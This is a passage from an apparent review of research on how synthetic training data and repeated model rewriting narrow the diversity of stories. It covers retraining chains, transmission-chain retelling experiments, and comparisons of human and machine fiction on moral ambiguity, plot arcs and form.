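This preserved variety about as well as training on 1,000 random human texts, and it gave slightly better accuracy on the everyday sentences. It also did the most to keep the models from putting nearly all the probability on one next word. The selection was partly self-correcting. After a round with many news articles, the model predicted news better, and the next selection contained more scientific abstracts.

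Nearly all the texts the method chose were human-written. It thus works mainly by finding human text without labels, and it needs human text in the pool. If the pool were almost entirely synthetic, the most surprising texts could be the most garbled.

Gambetta and colleagues took their news and abstract collections from the Reddit-story study but left out the stories, so how their method works on fiction is unknown. Their texts are 128 tokens long, about a hundred words, which is too short to contain most endings. They also note that starting every text with human words may hide some of the collapse, and that earlier studies share this weakness. In their runs, shorter human openings led to faster decline. The prompts in the Reddit chain made up less than a tenth of each text, so the problem is presumably smaller there.

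A more serious problem for rare plots is that the formula averages surprise over the whole text. A plot choice to which the model gives a probability of 1% contributes 4.6 nats. In a story of 389 tokens, the average length in WritingPrompts, that raises surplexity by a little over 1%. Differences in vocabulary and subject can change the score many times over, as the two examples with 1.6 and 44.5 show. Selecting by average surprise would therefore favour stories with unusual words and do little to favour those with an unusual ending in plain prose. Researchers could instead score the surprise of particular plot decisions, but someone would first have to identify them.

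### Ignoring confident predictions

Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, change how the model learns instead of what it reads. They observe that a model is unusually confident about text it wrote itself. During training, they therefore ignore every token to which the model already gives a probability above 0.9:

$$\text{loss}(p) = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if } p \le 0.9 \\ 0 & \text{if } p > 0.9 \end{cases}$$

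The motivation for leaving out samples comes from the bell curve whose spread shrinks each round. If the variance falls by a tenth per round, leaving out the tenth of the samples closest to the middle roughly restores it, because those samples contribute almost nothing to the variance. Leaving out too many makes the spread grow without limit. In the paper's simulation of this bell curve, a cutoff of 0.85 greatly delayed the collapse, but at 0.80 the variance could diverge.

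They tested the method on two models with about a billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, over six stages. At each stage, the newest model rewrote all the earlier data, and they added a new slice of human text. Human text therefore fell from 100% of the collection at the first stage to about a sixth at the last. To see what survived, they asked the models to choose between true and false statements about the first slice, which had been rewritten the most. They counted a model as failed when its accuracy dropped below 75%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

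Llama failed between the first and second rewriting when trained with the ordinary loss, but lasted for three rewritings when the loss ignored confident tokens. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues report this as 2.3 times longer in their summary and more than 1.7 times in their conclusion. The gains on standard tests of grammar, common sense and arithmetic were small. After five rounds on a mixed collection, Llama averaged 55.5% compared with 52.9% for the ordinary loss, and Gemma averaged 50.8% compared with 50.0%.

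On stories, the rule would affect only choices to which the model already gives a high probability. If one word decides what the woman with the letter does, no choice in the human versions passes the 90% cutoff, because she tells her cousins only 60% of the time. The model therefore learns from all five choices as usual. At a sampling temperature of 0.7, the cousins version doesn't pass 90% until the third model's output, when the rule begins to ignore it. By then she burns the letter without a verdict in fewer than one story in 100,000, so the rule takes effect too late to preserve that version.

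The method could help an ending that is somewhat less rare. Once the favoured choice exceeds 90%, the model learns only from the stories that do something else, and their combined probability rises until the favoured choice is back at 90%. But this would also raise the probability of alternatives that human writers use less than 10% of the time. The method limits the model's certainty regardless of how often human writers make the favoured choice, and it cannot distinguish a neglected plot from a mistake.

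### Studies of plot without a chain of rounds

None of these groups measured plot, moral framing or ambiguity. Several 2026 papers do measure something like plot, but none seems to retrain a model on its own stories over several rounds.

*CreativeInstruct* (2026) offers a partial counterexample to the idea that synthetic training data always narrow a model's output. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on more synthetic examples made its stories more diverse in meaning and narrative, and the scores were still rising at 12,000 examples, the largest number tested. General instruction data also did better than narrative examples alone, even in equal amounts. However, the examples came from a method designed to increase diversity, and the training happened only once. Testing whether a second model would preserve the gain would require a chain of models, each trained on the previous one's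 stories.

Asking a model for variety may not be enough to produce varied stories. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), models took turns writing; they could see all the earlier stories and were told to be as different as possible. Each model's stories became somewhat less alike, but they remained much more similar to each other than to human stories. A training set filled this way would still contain a narrow range of plots.

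Measures from other studies could be used to follow plot or tone through a chain. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) traced how themes move through a story, which emotions prevail and how varied the style is, but it compared training stages, not rounds of retraining. *DraMaze* (2026), a study of scripts for very short drama episodes, had one model group plot events by the mechanism that drives them, then calculated how evenly the events were spread over the groups. In 40-episode scripts, the spread generally became less even after episode 20. This happened as the script grew, without any training, so it doesn't show loss over rounds. But a similar method could be applied to whole stories from successive models.

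The Reddit chain would be a natural place to try this. Its test set has 15,138 prompts, so each model's answers form a sample large enough to count rare forms. If 1% of human stories have a certain form, a sample that size would contain about 150 of them, and chance would typically shift the number by about 12. A survival ratio of 0.5 would be visible after one round. A ratio of 0.9 would not, because a fall from 150 to 135 is hard to tell from chance, but six rounds at that ratio would leave only about 80. Human readers would need to check the labels, since a judging model that misses subtle open endings would understate their share in every round, and by more if later models write them more clumsily.

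## Experiments in which models retell a story many times

Retelling experiments need much less computing than experiments that retrain a model every round, because the model stays fixed and repeatedly reworks its own text. Writing tools that draft, rewrite and polish a story work in much the same way. Each pass through the model is a step, whereas a round includes training.

### The telephone game

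Psychologists have long run retelling experiments with people. In 1932 Frederic Bartlett described experiments in which one person retold a story, another retold that version, and so on. Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues recount his best-known case in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (2024). English participants retold "The War of the Ghosts", an unfamiliar story with mythical elements. The story became shorter and easier to follow, and one reteller turned the ghosts into a tribe called the Ghosts. Once the story had reached a conventional form, it changed little.

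Researchers of cultural evolution, who study how stories and beliefs change as people pass them on, call this design a transmission chain. Three steps are standard with human participants, according to *From Storytelling to Facebook*, but a chain that uses language models can easily have 50. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the machine version as a chain in which each input consists only of a fixed instruction and the previous output. A detail lost in one step can therefore come back only if the model happens to reinvent it.

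An attractor is a kind of text that chains from different starting points drift towards. The pull at any single step can be weak. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each rewrite has a 10% chance of resolving an open ending and a 1% chance of reopening a resolved one. In the long run, the share of open endings is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.10+0.01} \approx 9\%$$

whatever the chains started from:

| Steps | Open endings, if all start open | Open endings, if all start resolved |
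|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 60% | 4% |
| 10 | 37% | 6% |
| 20 | 18% | 8% |
| 50 | 9% | 9% |

Someone who checked only the first rewrite would find nine out of ten open endings intact.

### Fifty steps with six models

The most systematic study is *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, by Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024). They tested six assistant models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mixtral. They gave each model 20 human texts and told it to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new one inspired by it, or continue it. They ran five chains of 50 steps for each combination of model, text and instruction, 1,800 chains in total. The starting texts were scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments, so none was fiction.

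At each step, they used automatic tools to measure toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty in years of schooling, and length. To locate an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's value after 50 steps from its value in the human text:

$$\text{final} = I + s\times\text{initial}, \qquad \text{position} = \frac{I}{1-s}, \qquad \text{strength} = 1-s$$

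If $s$ is 0, the starting text has no effect on the result and the strength is 1. If $s$ is 1, the texts stay as different as they were at the start. For example, with $I=0.6$ and $s=0.2$ on the positivity scale, which runs from −1 to 1, a bitter text at −0.9 ends at 0.42 and a cheerful one at 0.9 ends at 0.78. Another 50 steps would bring them to 0.68 and 0.76, close to the attractor at 0.75.

Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. The difference in strength between continuing and rephrasing was probably between 0.22 and 0.42. Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties and quickly settled near zero. Continuing and taking inspiration also led to more positive texts than rephrasing.

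One starting text was a furious message to a former friend about lies and military service in Vietnam. After 50 steps of continuing the previous text, GPT-3.5 was writing a tender farewell to someone who had died. After 50 steps of taking inspiration from the previous text, it was writing an appeal for empathy and authentic relationships. When told to rephrase, it kept the quarrel but used calmer language, and the writer still ended the friendship.

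In the continuation task, each step passes on only the new text, so the original is presumably gone after the first step, and it would be surprising if its properties lasted. But the effect of freedom doesn't depend on this task. In another test, Perez and colleagues told Llama 3 to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical", and for every property except length, attraction grew with the amount of change requested.

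Raising the temperature also strengthened attraction when models rephrased a text or took inspiration from it, but made no clear difference when they continued it. In the retraining experiments, by contrast, low temperatures did the most damage. In a retelling chain, a higher temperature gives the model more chances to leave the original and drift towards what it tends to write anyway.

The formula yields an attractor whenever $s$ lies between −1 and 1, so finding one in every condition means little, and only the attractor's strength is informative. The formula also allows only one attractor per condition. The Llama 3 models' texts ended up in two clusters, one positive in tone and one negative, so a single position between them would describe few of the texts.

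Perez and colleagues also compared two assistants with their base models. Post-training strengthened the pull towards low toxicity but hardly moved the attractors for toxicity or positivity. The drift towards pleasant text may therefore begin before post-training. The researchers suggest that it may arise because developers had already filtered the pretraining data.

### Chains that start from a story

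An earlier retelling experiment used fiction. Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, asked MistralOrca, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to make up a story for its child. They then gave it the previous version, described as a story it had heard as a child, and asked it to tell that story to its own child, repeating this for 50 steps.

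The story changed in bursts, with stretches of unmodified retelling between them. From step 14 to step 41, the versions stayed similar to one another. The word "magic" lasted through almost the whole chain, while "learn" disappeared after a few steps. The researchers call these results preliminary, and they come from one chain produced by one small model. The instruction also asks for a children's story, which would favour magic regardless of the model's habits. The measure compares words, so it could miss a change in who was to blame for something, even during a long stable stretch.

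*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated paraphrasing falls into periodic cycles, in which the model keeps returning to a narrow set of wordings. Alternating between prompts or between models disturbed the cycles only slightly. Together with the quarrel that survived rephrasing, this suggests that strict paraphrase mostly preserves a story's plot even as the wording narrows.

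When the instruction is looser, the original plot disappears quickly. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) arranged participants in five-by-five grids. At each of 25 steps, every participant picked a story from a neighbour and elaborated on it creatively. All grids started from the same anecdote, in which John can't find his key and hears his cat playing with it behind the locked door. In grids of people, the final stories still included John, the cat and the keys. In grids of GPT-4o, the stories moved to the cosmos, and words such as "dreams" and "celestial" became common.

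The GPT-4o stories were on average more varied in wording than the human ones, with diversity scores of 0.88 and 0.82, but their diversity fell by about 0.03 over the steps. In grids that mixed people and GPT-4o, diversity rose by about 0.10 and ended higher than with people or GPT-4o alone. Machine retellings can thus move far from the original story and still become more alike. By the end, an everyday story about a lost key was a rare kind in those grids, and only the human retellers had kept it.

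### What happens to an open question

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, had ChatGPT-3 summarise a story, then summarise the summary, for three steps. One story, about a girl flying to Australia, contains morally ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her. The model resolved most of these ambiguities, usually choosing the negative reading.

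Human retellers had also closed open questions in this story. Most of the change came in the first retelling, and later versions were broadly stable. The experiment used one story and a model from January 2023. Its prompt also asked for a shorter text, which favors cutting any uncertainty that takes words to preserve.

This is the opposite of the drift towards kindness in the telephone game. This may be because a summary can only select from the existing story, while a free rewrite can replace parts of it. The direction matters less for ambiguity, because a character who is clearly a thief or clearly a helper leaves the reader with nothing to decide.

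Breithaupt and colleagues compared ChatGPT-3 with 348 people on 116 short stories, each retold three times. People replaced more than half of the concepts in each retelling. ChatGPT shortened the story sharply in the first retelling and then changed it little. Readers' ratings of how happy or sad the stories were stayed steady across retellings by both people and ChatGPT.

In one story, neighbours avoid a lonely old man's political talk by saying they have work to do, which the original makes clear is an excuse. In all three ChatGPT versions, the neighbours decline because of work. These versions are still sad, but the reader no longer has any reason to ask whether the neighbours behave well. The human versions also lost this ambiguity, because they dropped the neighbours, but they added a new conflict by inventing a couple who argue about politics.

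The following chain of retellings is an invented illustration, not the output of any model. It uses the plot about the woman who finds her father's letter, and the instruction at each step is to write an improved version.

1. **Human version.** She reads the letter at the sink, burns it, rinses away the ash and goes back to wrapping plates. Her cousin's boy carries the boxes to the van.
2. **First rewrite.** Her hands shake as she burns the letter, and she can't look at the boy.
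3. **Second rewrite.** That night the secret keeps her awake, and she wonders what her father would want.
4. **Third rewrite.** In the morning she drives to her cousins and tells them everything.
5. **Fourth rewrite.** They forgive her, and the two families share a meal at the farm.

Each version is a plausible improvement on the one before, and an editor comparing neighbouring versions might approve them all. The first rewrite adds a physical detail that implies the character is guilty. By the last step, the model's input is a story about confession, with no sign that she originally said nothing.

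### Drafting, reviewing and revising

The newest study, and the closest to how people now use these tools, is *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* by Li, Hu and colleagues (2026). Their chains had six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a fresh instance of the model handled each stage, and the rounds involved no training. The researchers scored diversity as one minus the average similarity in meaning between stories written from the same prompt.

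All-human chains scored 0.53 for diversity and all-model chains 0.19, although readers rated the model's stories as more creative, at 5.1 against 4.35 out of 7. The model's stories were already similar as drafts, and revision raised their diversity by only 0.024. Two of the model's chains independently produced a story about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

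Li and colleagues had another model, Grok 4.6, label what each contributor did to the elements of the story. Paraphrase made up 44% of the operations in the all-model chains. People more often dropped an element or changed its role. These changes didn't always make the story more open-ended. One human reviser replaced an ending that implied a character's fall from a cliff with one in which someone catches her.

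In other chains, a person took over one kind of stage and the model did the rest. The final diversity was 0.40 when people revised, 0.36 when a person planned, 0.28 when a person wrote the draft and 0.21 when people only reviewed. The model's later revisions removed some of what a human plan or draft had contributed, but the plan's contribution lasted better than the draft's. This suggests that an unjudged choice is more likely to survive machine rewriting if a person puts it in the plan or makes the last revision.

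The 2026 study used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, to write the retellings. No one seems to have run a long retelling chain with a current model, and a model that writes better might well change less of the story.

### Why a fixed model can't show collapse

In the calculation with the open endings, the chances of 10% and 1% never change. The long-run share of 9% is a property of the model before the first step, and repeated retelling only reveals it. After 50 steps, the same model will write a new story in a fresh conversation exactly as it did before.

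Training could change those chances. If a second model, trained on the first one's stories, resolved open endings 15% of the time and reopened resolved ones 0.5% of the time, its long-run share of open endings would be about 3%. The share could also stay at 9% or rise. Retelling experiments can't show which would happen, because they don't involve a second model.

The two processes can occur together when developers train on rewritten text, as Zibakhsh Shabgahi's group did. A human story in such a collection is retold several times and also goes through several rounds of training.

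Researchers could also use retelling to measure loss within a retraining chain. They would have every model in the chain retell the same open-ended stories for 20 or 50 steps, then compare the shares that remain open-ended. If the share fell from model to model, that would be evidence that a narrative feature is lost over rounds of retraining. The test would need little computation beyond the training itself.

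## Moral ambiguity, plot and form in human and machine stories compared

A retraining chain can pass on only what its first model writes, plus any human text that developers add. Researchers can examine those first stories without training anything. They have models write stories on premises similar to those of human stories, then count narrative features in both sets. These counts cover only one round, but they include the moral framing, chronology and endings that the retraining experiments left out.

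### Six versions of ten thousand stories

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed of these comparisons. They took 10,272 short stories from anthologies in Books3, a collection of digitised books that several developers have used as training data. Gemini 2.5 Flash read each story and wrote a prompt of at most 120 words describing its premise. Five newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5) then each wrote a story for every prompt. Every premise therefore has one human and five machine versions, except for 24 stories that the models refused to write. The stories average about 4,750 words.

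To choose which story features to count, Russell and colleagues had GPT-5.1 summarise 600 stories from a separate set of prompts in a fixed form, with entries such as characters, causes and time order. GPT-5.1 then compared the versions and proposed questions with fixed answers. One question was whether a story frames its protagonist's choices as clearly good, clearly bad or mixed. Another was how often the narrative jumps in time, rated from 1 to 5. After the researchers merged near-duplicates, 304 questions remained, and Gemini 3 Flash answered them for every story.

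They then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort from labelled examples, to tell human stories from machine ones. It used 257 of the questions and left out the 47 that depend on style, such as those about sentence rhythm. On new prompts it reached a macro-F1 of 93.2%, compared with 96.0% when it used all 304 questions. The F1 score for human stories combines the share of them that the program finds with the share of its "human" labels that are correct. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for machine stories.

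Programs that read the raw text did better still, at up to 99.9%, so narrative features aren't needed to detect machine fiction. Their advantage is that they still work after the prose is edited. Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite clichés and purple prose in 278 of its own stories, and the classifier's score on them fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. Developers who polish the prose of synthetic stories before training on them would presumably leave the plots mostly unchanged.

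Many moderate differences can add up to a score of 93.2%, so the score doesn't necessarily mean that people and machines write almost entirely different plots. If a feature appears in 59% of human stories and 38% of machine stories, someone who sorted an equal mix of both by that feature alone would get about 60% right. With 25 independent features like it, they would get about 86% right, even though each feature would still appear in about 38% of machine stories.

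The distances Russell and colleagues report also suggest that human and machine stories overlap a lot. They treated each story's answers as coordinates in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The centre of the human stories is on average 6.6 units from the centre of a model's stories, while a typical human story is about 33 units from the human centre.

### Moral judgement, subplots and broken chronology

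Russell and colleagues identified 30 core features on which human stories differ consistently from those of all five models. These are the averages for the ones closest to moral ambiguity, plot and form:

| Feature | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| Protagonist's choices framed as morally mixed | 59% | 38% |
| Openness of moralising (1–5) | 3.28 | 3.94 |
| Weight of moral or philosophical questions (1–5) | 3.26 | 3.68 |
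| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's own choice resolves the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Resolution through inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Jumps in time (1–5) | 2.40 | 2.12 |
| Reliance on flashbacks and flash-forwards (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.31 |
| Time jumps that delay a revelation (1–5) | 1.96 | 1.68 |

Machine stories give more weight to moral questions than human stories do, but they less often leave it unclear whether the protagonist acted rightly. A machine version of the plot about the woman who finds her father's letter would probably still be about whether she should tell her cousins, but it would be more likely than a human version to answer that question.

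The machine share of stories with morally mixed protagonists is about 0.64 times the human share, a moderate loss for one round. The category is broad, covering 59% of human stories. The version in which she burns the letter and nothing in the text judges her is a much narrower case, and its share could have fallen further.

The same division gives about 0.49 for stories with at least one subplot, but length may explain part of that. Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi wrote about 3,000 words on average, less than half the human average of 6,400, and a short story has less room for a second plot. Russell and colleagues showed that the classifier did equally well on a subset with matched lengths, so length doesn't explain its success, but they didn't adjust the averages in the table for length.

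The differences in chronology are smaller. After one round, machine stories are on average only 0.28 points more chronological than human ones on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7% of the range. When Russell and colleagues trained the classifier only on the questions about time, it scored 62.0%, the lowest of the nine narrative dimensions, compared with 80.2% for the questions about characters. A program given only each story's length scored 55.9%.

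An average may not show what happens to the most unusual stories, though. The same gap of 0.28 would arise if every story became slightly more linear, or if 9% of stories dropped from a rating of 5 to 2 and the rest stayed the same. The second case would be a serious loss of rare forms.

Russell and colleagues also chose the core features in a way that excludes rare ones. A feature qualified only if the human and machine averages differed by at least 0.20, which for a yes-or-no feature means 20 percentage points. If 10% of human stories have some form and machines never write it, the gap is only 10 points, too small to qualify. One of the questions offers "unresolved" as an answer for how the main chain of events ends, but that answer isn't among the core features. Russell and colleagues released the feature values, so other researchers could count the rarer answers.

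### How unusual the stories are

In the same study, Russell and colleagues also measured how unusual each story was with a method that doesn't depend on choosing features. They calculated each story's average distance to its 25 nearest neighbours and converted it to a percentile, so a story at 0.90 is more unusual than 90% of the stories in the comparison set. Human stories averaged 0.71 and machine stories 0.49. The human story was the most unusual of the six versions of a premise 57.8% of the time, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance.

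The relative difference between human and machine stories is larger among the rarest stories. Of the human test stories, 24.7% were in the rarest tenth of the whole collection and 3.0% in the rarest hundredth, compared with 7.1% and 0.6% of machine stories. Machine stories reached the rarest tenth 0.29 times as often as human ones, and the rarest hundredth 0.20 times as often. Cautious sampling would make the ratio fall with rarity like this, but the rarest hundredth contains only 83 stories, so the fall could be chance.

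The measure probably exaggerates the gap. The comparison set has five machine stories for every human one, and machine stories resemble each other, so a human story has fewer close neighbours. Comparing each source only with itself is safer. On that basis human stories are still more varied, but only modestly, lying about a fifth further from their own centre than a model's stories do from theirs.

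Models also produce unusual stories. Of the 827 test stories in the rarest tenth, 487 came from models, because there were many more machine stories than human ones. Kimi's stories were in that group about twice as often as Claude's, so the choice of model matters to a developer who wants variety. Some of these stories could be unusual because they are confused, since the distance measure doesn't distinguish an inventive plot from a broken one.

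All these figures depend on a model's reading of the stories. Two people checked 240 of Gemini's answers on 12 stories. Their average agreement with Gemini was 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and their agreement with each other was 0.74. That is encouraging, but with only 12 stories, each question, such as the one about moral framing, was checked at most 12 times. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a fifth of the machine stories. If it classifies subtly ambiguous human stories as morally clear, the true gap in moral ambiguity is wider than the table shows.

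### Stories that end badly

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, had people label the plots instead, although their study is now dated. They collected 819 Wikipedia synopses of lesser-known recent films and had GPT-4 write a counterpart to each from the genre and a reworded title and opening situation. Sixteen trained readers sorted 440 of the synopses by story arc (the path of the protagonist's fortune), with three readers judging each synopsis.

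The commonest arc in both groups was "man in a hole", in which the protagonist gets into trouble and out again. GPT-4 used it more than half of the time. The less common arcs differed much more:

| Arc | Human synopses | GPT-4 synopses | GPT-4 share divided by human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 14.6% | 1.3% | 0.09 |
| Fall, rise, fall | 9.3% | 1.7% | 0.18 |
| Steady rise | 4.4% | 13.0% | 3.0 |

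The steady rise is the rarest of these arcs in human films, yet GPT-4 wrote it three times as often as people did. The steady fall is the most common of the three, but its share shrank the most. If low-temperature sampling were the main cause, the rarest arcs should have lost the most. The pattern looks more like a preference for happy endings, as a scorer that rewards certain features would produce. Tian and colleagues suggest that preference training may be responsible. Comparing training stages can test this better.

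The figures 0.09 and 0.18 aren't clean estimates of survival ratios, for several reasons. If 0.09 did hold in every round, and a fifth of each training set were fresh human text, the steady-state formula would put steady falls at about 22% of their human share in the training sets. Nearly all of those would come from the human stories.

The human synopses are not GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 learned from a huge mixture of text, in which tragic plots could be more or less common than in a sample of recent films. The ratio also includes the effects of everything after pretraining, including post-training, the prompt and the sampling settings. A second model trained directly on GPT-4's synopses might copy their arcs quite faithfully, in which case the loss would happen once and not repeat.

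The numbers are also small. If about half of the 440 synopses were GPT-4's, the 1.3% is about three synopses and the 1.7% about four. By a standard approximation, the range compatible with chance variation is roughly 0.03 to 0.3 for the first ratio and 0.06 to 0.5 for the second. The readers' imperfect agreement on arcs (Cohen's kappa of 0.62) adds some noise. Even so, both ranges are well below 1, so it is fairly safe to conclude that GPT-4 avoided unhappy endings under these instructions.

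GPT-4 could still write other arcs when told to. When Tian and colleagues added information about story arcs to the prompt, their measure of narrative diversity rose by 45% over plain prompting. Developers who know which plots are missing can therefore recover some of them by requesting them in the prompt.

Newer models may have a different bias. In the 2026 comparison by Russell and colleagues, the labelling model tagged the settings of 88% of Gemini's stories as bleak and oppressive, yet Gemini also wrote the tidiest endings of the five models. A collection of stories could therefore become much darker without becoming more open-ended.

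### Protagonists whose story stays open

Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER in the Machine*, used a scheme by the literary scholar Baruch Hochman to study how stories portray their protagonists. The scheme describes characters with eight pairs of opposites, two of which concern ambiguity. A character is transparent or opaque depending on whether their thoughts and motives are clear to the reader or hidden, and closed or open depending on whether the story settles every question about them or leaves some part of their fate, choices or significance undecided.

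They compared 200 recent stories from Reddit's r/shortstories forum with 4,400 stories by eight models. The models were GPT-4o mini and seven open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all considerably older than those in *StoryScope*. Most protagonists in the human stories were open and most in the machine stories were closed, the only pair of opposites on which the two majorities differed. Models with at least 14 billion parameters wrote closed characters about as often as smaller models did.

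People and models hardly differed in transparency, because both overwhelmingly wrote characters whose motives the reader can see. If the woman burned the letter and the story gave no hint why, she would be unusual even in the human collection. Brei and colleagues point out that protagonists are usually the most fully developed characters, so minor characters might give a different result. The scheme also has no category for moral judgement, and a character can be classed as open because nobody learns whether she got home safely.

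The labels are less reliable here than in the other studies. Brei and colleagues tested their labelling model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, on 100 stories that people had also labelled. It reached a macro-F1 of 75% for closure and only 60% for transparency. It labelled 25% of the protagonists as closed, while people labelled 41% as closed. The comparison still holds if the model misses closed characters equally often in human and machine stories, but the test set is too small to be sure of that.

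The open models wrote several stories for each prompt, and all the protagonists got the same closure label for only 3% of the prompts. Some of this variation must be labelling error, but it suggests that these models leave protagonists' stories open fairly often. If so, a developer could raise the share of open stories by generating several for each prompt and keeping the open ones. This would be selection by a score that favours the rare form.

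### The same plot turns in many stories

All these studies count features one story at a time. A model can also write stories that look varied individually but keep using the same plot turns. *Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Franz Kafka. A man late for his train asks a policeman the way, and in the original the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. GPT-4 wrote 100 continuations at a temperature of 1, and none resembled Kafka's. In 50, the policeman told the man to take the second left, and in 16 he mentioned a bakery.

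To measure this, they cut a story into short segments and score how unusual each one is. They stop the story at every earlier point $j$ and have a model write 20 continuations from there. GPT-4 then judges how many of these contain roughly the same plot event as segment $i$. If $p_{i,j}$ is that fraction, the score of the segment is a weighted average of its negative logarithm:

$$\text{SG}_i = \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^{j}\,\ln p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^{j}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.9$$

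They call it the Sui Generis score, from the Latin for "of its own kind". Early points in the story get more weight, because an event that many continuations reach from the opening alone is especially predictable. The score is 0.7 if half of the continuations from every point contain the event, and 3.0 if one in 20 do. If none do, the logarithm has no finite value. The highest scores in their examples are 13.82, the negative logarithm of one millionth, so they presumably replace zero with one millionth. A story's average score therefore depends mainly on how many of its events never appear in any continuation.

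Xu and colleagues scored 50 Reddit stories and 50 television plot summaries, along with versions by GPT-4 and a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The human texts scored much higher than the machine versions, by more than six points in Llama's case. When GPT-4 wrote the continuations for Llama's stories, Llama's scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television summaries and 1.6 for the Reddit stories, so the two models share many plot turns.

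Readers' ratings give the score some support. Four people rated how surprising each segment of nine Llama stories was, and their average rating correlated with the score at 0.55. Paraphrasing a story hardly changed its score, so the score depends much more on events than on wording.

The comparison between people and machines is less fair than it looks, because the machine story comes from the same model as the continuations that Xu and colleagues compare it with, or from a similar one, and the human story doesn't. A fair test would need 20 people to continue Kafka's scene, and quite a few of them would probably have the policeman give directions too. The low machine scores show that models repeat themselves and each other, but not how often people do.

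### Comparing two people with two machines

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* provides the missing human comparison. It uses 44 prompts from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts forum, each with several popular human-written stories of 200 to 300 words. To reduce copying, it pairs only human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other. Ten models wrote two stories for each prompt. A judge then saw a reference story and two candidates on the same prompt, and chose the one whose narrative was closer to the reference.

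When the reference was a human story, the judge chose between another person's story and a model's story, and it picked the other person's as the closer match 30.8% of the time across all ten models. It would have done so half of the time if people's stories resembled each other as much as they resembled the models' stories. When the reference was a model's story, the judge picked another story by the same model 80% to 90% of the time for most models outside the OLMo series of small models. Kimi K2.5 was the main exception, at 73.9%.

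In this large comparison, GPT-5 broke each story down into themes, actions and outcomes, and another model measured how similar these were. On a sample of 100 comparisons, this method agreed with human readers 82% of the time, while the readers agreed with each other 86% of the time. The readers also found that a human story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's, although only 11 of the 100 comparisons tested this.

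A human story can be closer to a machine's than to another human's if human stories are like points scattered around a centre and machine stories are like points bunched near it. In a space with many dimensions, two scattered points are typically about 1.4 times as far from each other as each is from the centre, so a story at the centre is closer to almost every human story than the human stories are to each other.

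The distances that Russell and colleagues report are consistent with this, even though their stories are much longer and come from published books. By the same geometry, two random human stories would lie about 47 units apart, a human and a machine story about 44, and two stories by the same model about 39. A model may closely approximate the typical human story, which helps it when stories are compared individually, while its stories as a group vary less.

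Telling the models to differ from earlier stories helped only a little, and changing the sampling settings had even less effect. The study tested temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 and several top-p thresholds on three OLMo models. Top-p had no consistent effect, and temperature clearly mattered only for the OLMo model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. For that model, the rate at which the judge matched its two stories fell from 99.2% to 76.9% as the temperature rose.

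This complicates the earlier argument that cautious sampling is a major threat to rare stories. A finished assistant's distribution may already be so narrow that the temperature makes little difference, in which case developers who sample from it at a temperature of 1 would still lose rare plots.

The stories in this study are about a page long, which leaves little room for a subplot or a nonlinear timeline. Every human story also had at least 100 upvotes, and popular forum stories are probably less strange than the average submission, so human stories could well vary more than the study measured.

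### What the prompts contribute

Reddit's writers and the models in that study answered the same prompts. In most of the other comparisons, the human author worked without a prompt, and the researchers reconstructed one afterwards. This especially affects the results in *StoryScope*, because Gemini's prompts describe theme as well as plot. One of them, from a crime story about a scientist who examines burned remains, includes the instruction to show how the case changes her, "forever altering her perspective on the living and the dead". A model that follows this instruction will write a story about inner change and state its theme fairly openly. The table counts both features as typical of machines, but here they come from the prompt.

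The prompt-writing model had instructions to convey each story's essence, theme and style, so this is unlikely to be an isolated case. But a reconstructed prompt also gives the models some of the human author's ideas, and a model that had to make up its own premises would probably produce a narrower collection. It is hard to tell which effect is larger. The table may overstate the difference between people and models in moralising, and it probably understates the difference in variety of subject.

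Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, used the machine stories from *StoryScope* to study the influence of prompts more directly. For 10,248 prompts, the study compares two distances. $D_{\text{same}}$ is the average difference in narrative features between two models' stories on the same prompt. $D_{\text{matched}}$ is the average difference when the second model's stories answer the three most similar other prompts. The index is

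$$\text{RCI} = \frac{D_{\text{matched}} - D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{matched}}}$$

The measure averaged 0.409, so two models' stories on the same prompt were about 41% closer than their stories on similar prompts. Sedaghat Payam describes this as measurable convergence between models.

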